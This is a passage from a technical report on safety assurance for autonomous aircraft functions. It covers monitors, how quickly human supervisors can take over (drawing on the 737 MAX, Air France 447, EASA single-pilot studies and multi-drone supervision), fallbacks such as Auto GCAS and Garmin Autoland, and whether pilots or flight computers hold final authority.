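Restricting the conditions of use may be the most powerful remedy, because a simple check can replace the hardest monitoring task. The NASA network performed well only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. An operator who flew only in those hours could enforce the limit with a clock instead of building a monitor that recognises unfamiliar shadows. Similar rules could exclude wet runways, snow or low cloud. But such rules work only for conditions that someone has identified and can measure, so limiting the hours would not protect against a line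 of fresh tar at 11 a.m. Each rule also makes the system less useful.

The A330's algorithm, a conventional check, failed once in 28 million hours, but that record depended on how rarely it faced the data-spike fault. The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the fault in over 128 million hours of operation of the measuring units. A camera network encounters new light, weather and markings on every flight, so its monitor may face difficult cases far more often. To provide coverage of 0.999 or better, the monitor would have to handle nearly all of them correctly, and neither the Collins demonstration nor the NASA studies measured whether a monitor can.

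## Whether supervisors notice and take over in time

If a monitor misses a failure, the supervisor is the last safeguard. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act while the aircraft can still recover.

In the altitude-floor example, the aircraft was sinking at 7 m/s, and an automatic fallback had to start about 25 m above the floor. If a person needs 5 s to respond, the aircraft sinks another 35 m in that time, so the alert has to come about 60 m above the floor.

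Even 60 m is too low if the fault is still getting worse. Suppose the autonomous function keeps pushing the nose down, accelerating the aircraft downward at 2.94 m/s², until the person's correction takes effect. After six seconds (five for the person and one for the system), the aircraft has lost 95 m and is sinking at nearly 25 m/s. It needs another 103 m to pull up. Allowing 10 m for altimeter error, the alert must come 208 m above the floor. The same push raised the automatic fallback's starting height by only 10 m.

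During a landing, the designer cannot give the pilot more time to respond by keeping the aircraft higher. An aircraft descending at 3.5 m/s sinks 17.5 m, or 57 feet, in five seconds. If the landing network first goes wrong below that height, the wheels touch the ground before a pilot who takes five seconds to respond has done so.

Five seconds is an assumption that suits a supervisor who is watching closely and knows what the alert means. People supervising a reliable system are less likely to do either. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, a 2026 paper on supervising ground and air vehicles, describes the usual pattern, in which attention drifts during long routine monitoring and then a rare hazard suddenly requires a great deal of it.

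### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after automatic trim software repeatedly pushed their noses down. All 346 people on board died. The software, called MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, when a sensor showed a high angle of attack and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It was conventional code, but it activated without a pilot's command, and Boeing relied on the pilots to override it if it malfunctioned.

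The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond to unwanted stabiliser movement. They would recognise it from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the force on the control column, and counter it with the normal controls. If it continued, they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes cutting off the electric trim with two switches. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the control forces, but did not define "immediate" in seconds.

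On this basis, Boeing classified the failure condition as major. If the assessment had not relied on the pilots to respond, the condition would probably have been classified as catastrophic. The rule against catastrophic single failures would then have excluded the design, because one faulty sensor could activate it.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test therefore measured how pilots respond to one symptom, while the crews had to work out which of several symptoms mattered most.

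On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS first moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain began trimming the other way about three seconds after that movement ended, roughly 12 seconds after it started, but only partly reversed it. Five seconds after the captain stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. The aircraft was still out of trim, though, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

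The Lion Air crew countered the software more than 20 times in six minutes without identifying the problem as a runaway stabiliser. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. After several nose-down movements, their captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cutout switches, and the crew completed the flight with manual trim. A crew could therefore survive the fault, but only if someone understood it in time, which was harder than noticing it.

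The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The NTSB also wanted aircraft systems that show pilots which action has priority. Such systems shorten the time pilots need to understand a failure, but only if the aircraft can diagnose it.

### Air France flight 447

The NTSB compares these crews' difficulties with those on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency, after the stall had begun. The aircraft hit the sea a little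 over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The disconnection was easy to notice. But according to the NTSB's summary of the French investigators' final report, the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked probes from the succession of failure messages, or connect the messages with the right procedure. The investigators recommended studying a dedicated warning for such cases.

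A handover of this kind is a poor fallback for an autonomous function. The automation disengaged because its information had become unreliable, and the pilots were left with the same information. A supervisor therefore needs independent information that remains usable after the failure, and the aircraft should preferably stay stable while the pilot uses it.

### EASA's study of flying with one pilot in the cockpit

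A supervisor has more time to respond during cruise than during take-off or landing. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and its German counterpart DLR carried out EASA's study of letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then worked through a list of events, from a call by air traffic control to an engine failure, and compared how one pilot and two pilots would cope with each.

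In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator, one in which a passenger's illness worsened in stages and one in which the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The captain left the cockpit at the start and came back about two minutes after the first officer called. The procedure barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

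The hydraulic failure set off a clear alert that the procedure listed as a reason to call the captain, and most first officers called at once. The illness had no such trigger, so the timing of the calls varied more. Four first officers called early because they expected the workload to rise, while five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate diversion.

First officers had more trouble deciding alone than noticing problems. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer began a diversion without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews later changed their choice of airport. One first officer chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. After the hydraulic failure, another first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which moved the aircraft away from airports in the British Isles. One of the returning captains also missed the notice of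 Lisbon's closure and chose to divert there.

The captain broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and a captain is unlikely to sit idle beside a colleague with a double hydraulic failure. A safety case that depends on the rule would assume that crews follow it, and they often do not, even in a simulator.

Workload varied widely. During the hydraulic failure, three first officers rated their mental demand between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another rated it close to zero. One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because of a second warning. Pilots said the task would have been much harder in a less automated aircraft.

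Pilots probably took over better in these trials than they would in service, because they knew that something would interrupt the rest period and the captains had not been asleep. However, every run included a period with one pilot, so the trials cannot show how many of the mistakes a normal crew would also have made. The researchers treat the results as a way to find hazards, not to estimate how often they occur.

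The second experiment did include sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, had five crews fly an Airbus A320 simulator in the early morning. An airport closure cut short three crews' rest after 67 minutes, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews completed their rest of two and a half hours and faced the same fire 40 minutes after waking. The two groups dealt with the fire equally fast. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the woken pilot did not feel fit to help, so the other did all the work. With so few crews, the equal times are weak evidence that waking up is harmless.

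*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) also records that 80% of the crews in this experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period, when one pilot stayed awake while the other rested. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The final report identifies three main obstacles:

- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. The researchers found no equipment that could match a colleague's range of observation. Cabin crew might look in every 15 minutes, but a cargo aircraft has no cabin crew.
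- **Sleep inertia.** Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand and put on a mask in that time.
- **Cross-checking.** A system can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no replacement for a second pilot's check on decisions in general.

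A less technical problem is that the pilot flying may need the toilet before the other is fully awake.

Because of these obstacles, the researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. They lacked evidence partly because manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems. The researchers examined single-pilot operation of whole flights separately. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it can recommend that concept for large airliners. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency will reconsider solo cruise once developers have built and tested cockpits that manage workload, track the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an autonomous safety backup.

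### One supervisor for several aircraft

An alert supervisor on the ground might still be too busy with one aircraft to notice trouble on another. *GURU* (2026) explains that current American rules for small civil drones prohibit one person from acting as pilot in command of more than one at a time without a waiver. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how far that limit could be raised.

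The most optimistic evidence comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024). Six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated drones over the Dallas area, first about 30 at once and later about 76. In each hour-long trial, they had to watch for one and then two approaching crewed aircraft, and pause operations when the weather turned bad. Sensors on their bodies measured heart rate, eye movements and other signs of workload. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets, although a standard modelling tool had predicted overload in both cases.

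Adams and colleagues go too far when they say that this debunks the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. All six pilots flew the larger number of drones after practice with the smaller number. The weather change was the only event that required them to pause operations, since the encounters with crewed aircraft did not. Some pilots were slow to notice the change, and a few had still not paused operations more than five minutes after the update. However, the experimenters showed the weather as a few lines of text on a slide instead of in the pilots' usual tools, so a proper alert might have solved the problem.

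In a NASA experiment described in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025), 12 licensed pilots supervised either four or twelve simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay. They had to contact air traffic control as each aircraft took off, landed, and entered or left controlled airspace, which came to seven calls for a northbound flight. With twelve aircraft, they rated their workload close to the top of the scale. They often made errors, such as using the wrong callsign, with both four and twelve aircraft.

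Saephan and Sadler used the recorded radio calls to model the supervisor as a queue. If s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy, the average wait before a call can start is

W = ρs/(1 − ρ)

Calls lasted about 14 seconds. The model allows no time for a supervisor to switch between aircraft, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is unrealistic. The last column below uses the same formula but adds five seconds to each call for switching attention.

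| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait with 5 s for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 12 s |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 56 s |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | About 3.5 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | The queue keeps growing |

Earlier research suggested that operators perform worse when they are busy for less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By that measure, one supervisor could reasonably handle six to ten air taxis if switching between aircraft took no time. With five seconds for switching, eight aircraft would keep the supervisor busy 74% of the time. The supervisor could handle an urgent alert first, but would still have to break off a conversation and work out what was happening to a different aircraft.

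A NASA working group has suggested that the number of interventions matters more than the number of aircraft, which would make the Wing and NASA results compatible. Wing's drones fly and avoid traffic by themselves, so adding one creates hardly any work, whereas each air taxi added its own series of radio calls. A workload limit should therefore cap the expected demands on the supervisor instead of the number of aircraft. *GURU* also cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

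Wisk, which is developing an autonomous air taxi, has since tested a much lower ratio with NASA: one supervisor oversaw three simulated aircraft flying among conventional traffic on instrument routes between two Bay Area airports. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists response times, task delays, awareness and workload among the measurements, but Wisk and NASA gave no results with the announcement.

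### Skills that fade without practice

A supervisor who notices a failure in time must still be able to fly the aircraft or choose a sound alternative. Automation takes away the routine work that keeps those skills fresh. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one simulator study, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-eye control fairly well but lost more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In another, with 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

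This matters because the 737 MAX and Air France crews struggled most with diagnosis, which is a thinking skill. But the studies are observational, and Gan and Gan caution that they do not isolate loss of practice as the cause.

In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal flights. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and would have difficulty finding out how often they flew by hand. American airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. This keeps them used to landing, but three smooth landings in clear weather give them no practice in recognising when a neural network has mistaken a road for the runway.

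If the network made every landing, airlines would have to schedule manual landings or use a simulator just to meet the existing rule. Simulator sessions can also cover rare failures, but pilots expect something to go wrong in a simulator. To measure whether supervisors notice failures, an airline would need to insert them without warning into long, uneventful sessions.

Gan and Gan also use an economic model to show why good automation may discourage practice. The better an automatic checker works, the less an organisation gains from keeping its people skilled. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker keeps its people in practice and still catches 75% when the checker first fails. These figures are calculated, not measured in pilots,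 but they show why a maker cannot assume that supervisors will keep their current skills after years of reliable service.

### Taking the person out of the time-critical path

Better alerts, lower workload and practice all help supervisors take over faster, but none can reliably cut the time to a second or two. Designers therefore usually automate the first response and leave the supervisor to decide what to do next. How much a supervisor can reduce the risk depends on how long the aircraft can safely wait for them to act.

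| Situation | Time available | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance goes wrong at fifty feet | About 4 s | Automatic fallback |
| Cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 s of useful consciousness | Automatic descent, while the pilots put on masks |
| Route planner turns 10 degrees off an approved route at 100 m/s | Nearly a minute before the aircraft is a kilometre off | A supervisor already watching that aircraft; otherwise an automatic limit |
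| Passenger falls ill in cruise | Usually many minutes | A person, preferably with a second person to check the choice of airport |

The times depend on the surroundings as well as the function. Flying a kilometre off route may be harmless over the sea but fatal in a valley. With twelve air taxis, the average wait in NASA's model would use up nearly the whole minute before the supervisor looked at the planner's mistake.

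Rutten and colleagues assumed this division of work in their assessment of solo cruise. The aircraft would avoid other traffic and begin an emergency descent automatically, while the pilot monitored the manoeuvre. They warn that an automatic manoeuvre can surprise the pilot and interrupt another task. The display therefore has to show what the aircraft is doing and why, or the pilot may mistake a correct escape manoeuvre for another fault and override it.

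## Whether fallbacks reach safety, and who has final authority

Unlike a self-driving car, which can usually brake to a stop when its software fails, an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere it can land. A fallback therefore has to leave the aircraft able to get there and land safely. In the fog-landing example, the go-around takes the aircraft away from the ground but leaves it in the air with less fuel and the same unreliable camera network. The go-around is safe only if the aircraft can then land somewhere else without that network.

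| Fallback | Where it leads | What must still work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect and hand back control | A person flies the aircraft | The controls, and a person with good information | The person is not ready, or has the same bad data |
| Hold or return | The aircraft circles, hovers or flies back to base | Navigation, flight control, fuel or battery | Fuel or battery runs out before the problem is solved |
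| Divert and land | A chosen runway or landing site | Navigation, flight control, enough power to get there | The site is closed, too short or out of reach |
| End the flight | The ground below | An independent cut-off or parachute | The aircraft comes down on people |

A proof that ends with the aircraft in a holding circle clear of terrain establishes safety only until the fuel runs out.

One fault can also disable several fallbacks at once. A drone that loses satellite navigation may be unable to return to base or reach another site, leaving it able only to land where it is or cut its motors. The designer therefore has to work out which fallbacks would still be available after each failure.

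Ending the flight needs the least from the aircraft, but the designer still has to control where it comes down. Without air resistance, a drone flying at 10 m/s at a height of 100 m would fall for about 4.5 seconds after its motors stop and travel 45 m forwards. It therefore has to cut its motors at least that far inside its permitted area. A parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s makes the impact gentler, but the descent takes 20 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind could carry the drone 160 m in that time.

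### Landing after a failure

Designers of automatic landing systems have long had to choose whether the system hands control back to the pilot after a failure or continues the landing. A *fail-passive* system disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim and close to its path, but the pilot has to complete the landing or go around. A *fail-operational* system can finish the landing with its remaining components if one fails below a set height, called the alert height. If the failure happens above that height, the crew can break off the approach.

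A fail-passive system needs only two computers that calculate the same command and compare results. If they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so both disconnect. A fail-operational system needs either three computers, so that two can outvote a faulty one, or two self-checking pairs. It also needs duplicate sensors, power supplies and actuators, because otherwise a single failure, such as the loss of a shared generator, could disable the whole system.

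Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds. One computer in a pair will fail during about 1.7 landings in a million, and with a fail-passive system a pilot has to take over near the ground each time. The chance that two independent pairs both fail in the same 30 seconds is about three in a trillion. But if one computer failure in 1,000 disables both pairs, that chance is more than a thousand times higher, at about three in a billion.

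The maker of a fail-passive system must therefore show that every relevant failure leads to a clean disconnection and that ordinary pilots can cope with it at the height where it happens. For a fail-operational system, the pilot's reaction matters less, but the maker must show that the channels are independent and that none has failed unnoticed before the aircraft passes the alert height.

EASA's 2026 draft guidance for air operations also defines a "fail-operational hybrid landing system", which combines a fail-passive automatic system with separate guidance, such as a head-up display, that lets the pilot finish the landing by hand. The pilot acts as the second channel, so the separate guidance must not depend on whatever made the automatic system disconnect.

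For the fog landing, a fail-passive camera system with an automatic go-around may be enough until touchdown, but the system that steers the aircraft along the centreline afterwards has to be fail-operational.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on American F-16s since 2014. It protects pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the path is safe.

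In one case, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, could only shout "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots have to fly low and dive at targets, and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not activating needlessly and on its recoveries being similar to those the pilots would fly themselves.

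*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formally defines *nuisance-free*. One condition is that at least one control must reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because if a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too early.

Even a last-moment recovery can start quite high. Popular Science describes two unconscious pilots whom the system saved over Nevada, activating at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. An F-16 diving at 60 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 350 m if it takes two seconds to roll upright. It then pulls up at five g. One of those g roughly offsets gravity, so the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about v²/(4g), or 1,000 m, and loses another 500 m. The total is about 850 m, or 2,800 feet.

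The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The test team at first let pilots do this at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. In an account published by NLR, Mark Skoog, who later led NASA's multi-monitor work, explains that testing changed the team's attitude, because even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft through the minimum altitude. A designer can preserve the pilot's authority without this risk by requiring a deliberate action, such as holding down a switch, instead of treating any pressure on the stick as an override.

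The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither figure has a date, so the current total may be higher. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

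Auto GCAS cannot help if the equipment it relies on has failed. A Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. The air force has since said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

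Needless activations are a bigger problem in light aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FAA, tested NASA's version of the system in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. But position data from more than 8,000 real flights showed that over 30% would have had at least one needless activation, especially near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose.

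*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few needless activations in 53 flights by test pilots using a related version. At the rate Hook and colleagues found, about 16 of those flights would have had a needless activation. Differences in tuning or in how the aircraft were flown may explain the gap. Hook and colleagues also traced at least one false activation to altitude errors in the recorded data.

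A protection rate of 98.5% would be excellent for pilots who are otherwise about to crash, but too low for a fallback meant to make an unproven function acceptable. In the earlier example of a hazardous failure condition, the monitor and fallback together could let through only one failure in 1,000, whereas this fallback alone would let through 15 in 1,000.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

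Garmin Autoland diverts and lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* explains that a passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if it detects no pilot activity. It then chooses an airport, plans a route that accounts for terrain and bad weather, communicates with air traffic control and lands.

On 20 December 2025, Garmin Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. According to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the aircraft's emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically when the cabin altitude passed the safe limit. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near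 Denver, flew the aircraft there and landed it.

Neither pilot was incapacitated. They could have taken over but judged it safer to leave Autoland engaged and monitor it. The operator said Autoland's automatic radio messages had led to mistaken reports of incapacitation, according to Aviation A2Z (2025). The error was harmless here, but controllers who believe that nobody is flying will plan differently than if they knew a pilot might take over at any moment. A conscious pilot therefore needs a way to correct the messages a system sends on the aircraft's behalf.

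This division of authority makes sense for a loss of pressure. The automatic system acts first because the pilots may have only seconds of useful consciousness, and pilots who remain alert keep the right to disconnect it. But the flight did not test the situation Garmin mainly designed the system for, where the pilot is unconscious and there are passengers on board.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, but only one activation in a real emergency had been recorded, as Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. One success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the system works more than 5% of the time. The case for relying on it therefore has to come from the tests and analysis behind its certification.

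### NASA's tests of drone contingencies

NASA has tested how a drone over a city might choose between fallbacks. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe flights of an eight-rotor drone over an empty test range, with buildings and crowds simulated in its software. In 61 flights from August 2021 to July 2022, the monitoring computer only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could send commands to the drone's commercial autopilot.

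The computer used a fixed order of priority:

- **Land immediately** if satellite navigation failed or the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left.
- **Fly to an assigned landing site** if the pilot's radio link failed.
- **Hover** if the drone came within 50 feet of an obstacle, so that the pilot could take over.

A drone that had lost its link and was also running out of battery would land at once instead of trying to fly home. A separate check allowed only commands that the autopilot could carry out in its current state. It always allowed an immediate landing, but allowed hovering only when navigation was working properly. Resuming the planned route also required the pilot's permission, which stopped the drone from switching back and forth by itself.

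The pilot could use a switch on the radio controller to open a relay and disconnect the monitoring computer from the autopilot. On one flight, the computer commanded the aircraft to hover twice near virtual buildings, then to fly to the assigned site, and finally to land immediately. Each time, the pilot confirmed that the command had worked, took over and continued the test.

Near the end of another flight, the pilot also overruled the computer on a real safety issue. The computer detected a low battery and called for an immediate landing, but the pilot made the drone hover, asked the ground station to confirm the reading, and then flew back towards the launch point and landed. The decision was probably sound, because 200 seconds of battery at 5 m/s would carry a drone 1 km, and the sides of the test area were only about 0.6 km long. If the battery estimate had been too high, though, the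 detour could have ended in a crash.

The immediate landing on the earlier flight is harder to justify. The computer chose its response to a possible loss of control by combining the likelihood of losing control with the harm a crash would do. In *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, a "probable" loss of control leads to an immediate landing if a crash would have at least a 75% chance of seriously injuring or killing someone. A crash is most likely to be that dangerous over a dense crowd. A controlled landing there is better than an uncontrolled fall, but it could be worse than flying on if the drone is healthy. In these tests the drone was healthy, and the computer rated the risk as high because the engineers had entered a strong wind as an input.

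In the tests, the computer usually selected the intended response and the autopilot obeyed it quickly. The tests did not show that each response would end safely, because NASA did not set out to judge how the autopilot flew after changing mode, and the pilot usually took over within seconds. The same commercial autopilot also had to fly every fallback, so a command to land would have achieved nothing if that autopilot had lost control. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete run-time assurance system would need an independent, highly assured controller for that case.

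### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the flight computers should have final authority in an airliner. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, hard limits prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps up, or raising the nose far enough to stall. The Boeing 777 has soft limits that the pilot can override. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

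The best argument for hard limits is that a pilot in an emergency can demand maximum performance without judging how much is safe. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to its best climb without stalling it. The F-16 tests support this argument, because a small pilot mistake could make a recovery fail when it would otherwise have worked.

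The best argument for soft limits is that no designer can foresee every emergency. In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The pilots pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed to withstand in normal service. The aircraft was damaged, but everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery impossible. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive, so the case does not settle the dispute.

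Hard limits are dangerous when the data behind them are false. On Qantas flight 72, a protection against stalling pushed the nose down because of a false angle of attack. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze. The computers used the two frozen sensors because their readings agreed, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and later switched off one of the units supplying air data, which removed the hard limits.

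Airbus computers also drop these limits automatically when they detect unreliable data. This happened on Air France flight 447, so the pilot could pull the nose up into a stall that normal protection would have prevented. Soft limits always carry a similar risk, because a frightened or disoriented pilot can override them.

An assessor cannot infer how each function behaves from a company's general philosophy. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped electric trim that was pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS on the 737 MAX, so pilots could not stop the software by pulling back, the most natural way to resist it. The question of authority also arises when a function intervenes gradually. The blending filter of Singletary and colleagues leaves the pilot some control on the way to a limit but none at the limit.

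Hard limits seem best suited to dangers that leave no time for discussion and that several independent sensors can measure. Even then, the crew needs a way to exclude a faulty sensor's data, as the Lufthansa pilots did. Excluding the data is safer than letting the crew override the protection with the stick, because it requires a deliberate decision rather than a reflex.

### When the supervisor is on the ground

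A remote supervisor has a weaker claim to final authority than a pilot on board, because the supervisor cannot feel the aircraft move, sees delayed data and may be watching several aircraft. But the supervisor may have information that the monitor lacks, for example that the assigned landing site is full of people.

If the supervisor wants a fallback that the monitor has not triggered, the aircraft can normally carry it out, provided an assured check confirms the fallback is possible. Stopping a fallback that the monitor has triggered is more dangerous. The design could require the supervisor to name the monitor they are overruling and confirm the decision, and the override could expire after a short time. The override should not silence the other monitors, because a supervisor who rejects a false battery warning has no reason to switch off terrain protection.

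The override must also end if the link fails. Suppose a supervisor suppresses a terrain warning to inspect a cliff and then loses contact with the drone. If the suppression stays in force, neither a monitor nor a person can stop it from hitting the cliff. A designer who copied NASA's relay would therefore have to make sure it reconnected the monitoring computer whenever the pilot's radio failed.

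The aircraft first has to determine when to treat its link as lost. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 150 m if it waits 10 seconds for the signal to return, and 900 m if it waits a minute. A longer wait prevents some needless flights home but leaves the drone unsupervised for longer. The drone could slow down or hover while it waits, if it has enough battery. If the signal hasn't returned by the end of the wait, the drone should start its lost-link plan, and land sooner if its battery or navigation fails on the way.

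During NASA's tests, the signal on the telemetry link, which carries data to the ground station, weakened unexpectedly for a moment, and the autopilot's own safety function began flying the drone to a landing site. The pilot used a separate control link to make the drone hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. The autopilot had acted independently of NASA's monitoring computer. Designers need a rule for which safety function prevails when two of them command different actions, and NASA has since begun work on coordinating them.

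If a radio mast fails, every drone in a fleet that depends on it may start to return at the same time, and routes that are safe for one drone may bring twenty together over the same landing site. The lost-link plan therefore needs to give each drone a separate route, height or arrival time that works without instructions from the ground.

When contact returns, the aircraft should finish its current manoeuvre unless the supervisor, after seeing the aircraft's present state, deliberately orders another. This is safer than returning control to the supervisor automatically, because the aircraft may be halfway through a landing, and an old command still waiting in the radio system could interrupt it.

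### What the service records can show

The case for Auto GCAS nearly failed because of incomplete statistics. According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident study and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to turn numbers of accidents into rates. Adding those hours showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

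The count of saves has the same weakness. Each save produces a recording and a surviving pilot, but a situation in which the fallback would have failed goes unrecorded if it never arose or if the pilot recovered first. Even if Auto GCAS had never failed in service, 11 saves would show with 95% confidence only that it works in more than about 76% of such emergencies. The test programme is stronger evidence, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about one in 560, but only for dives like those the testers chose.

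Some of the pilots Auto GCAS saved might also have recovered without it. NOWnews reports that in December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot flying without Auto GCAS passed out, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before the pilot woke after repeated calls from another pilot and flew home. Auto GCAS intervenes only at the last moment, so few of the pilots it saved are likely to have had time to do the same. A system that intervened earlier would record more apparent saves, but a larger share of them would be pilots who would have recovered anyway.

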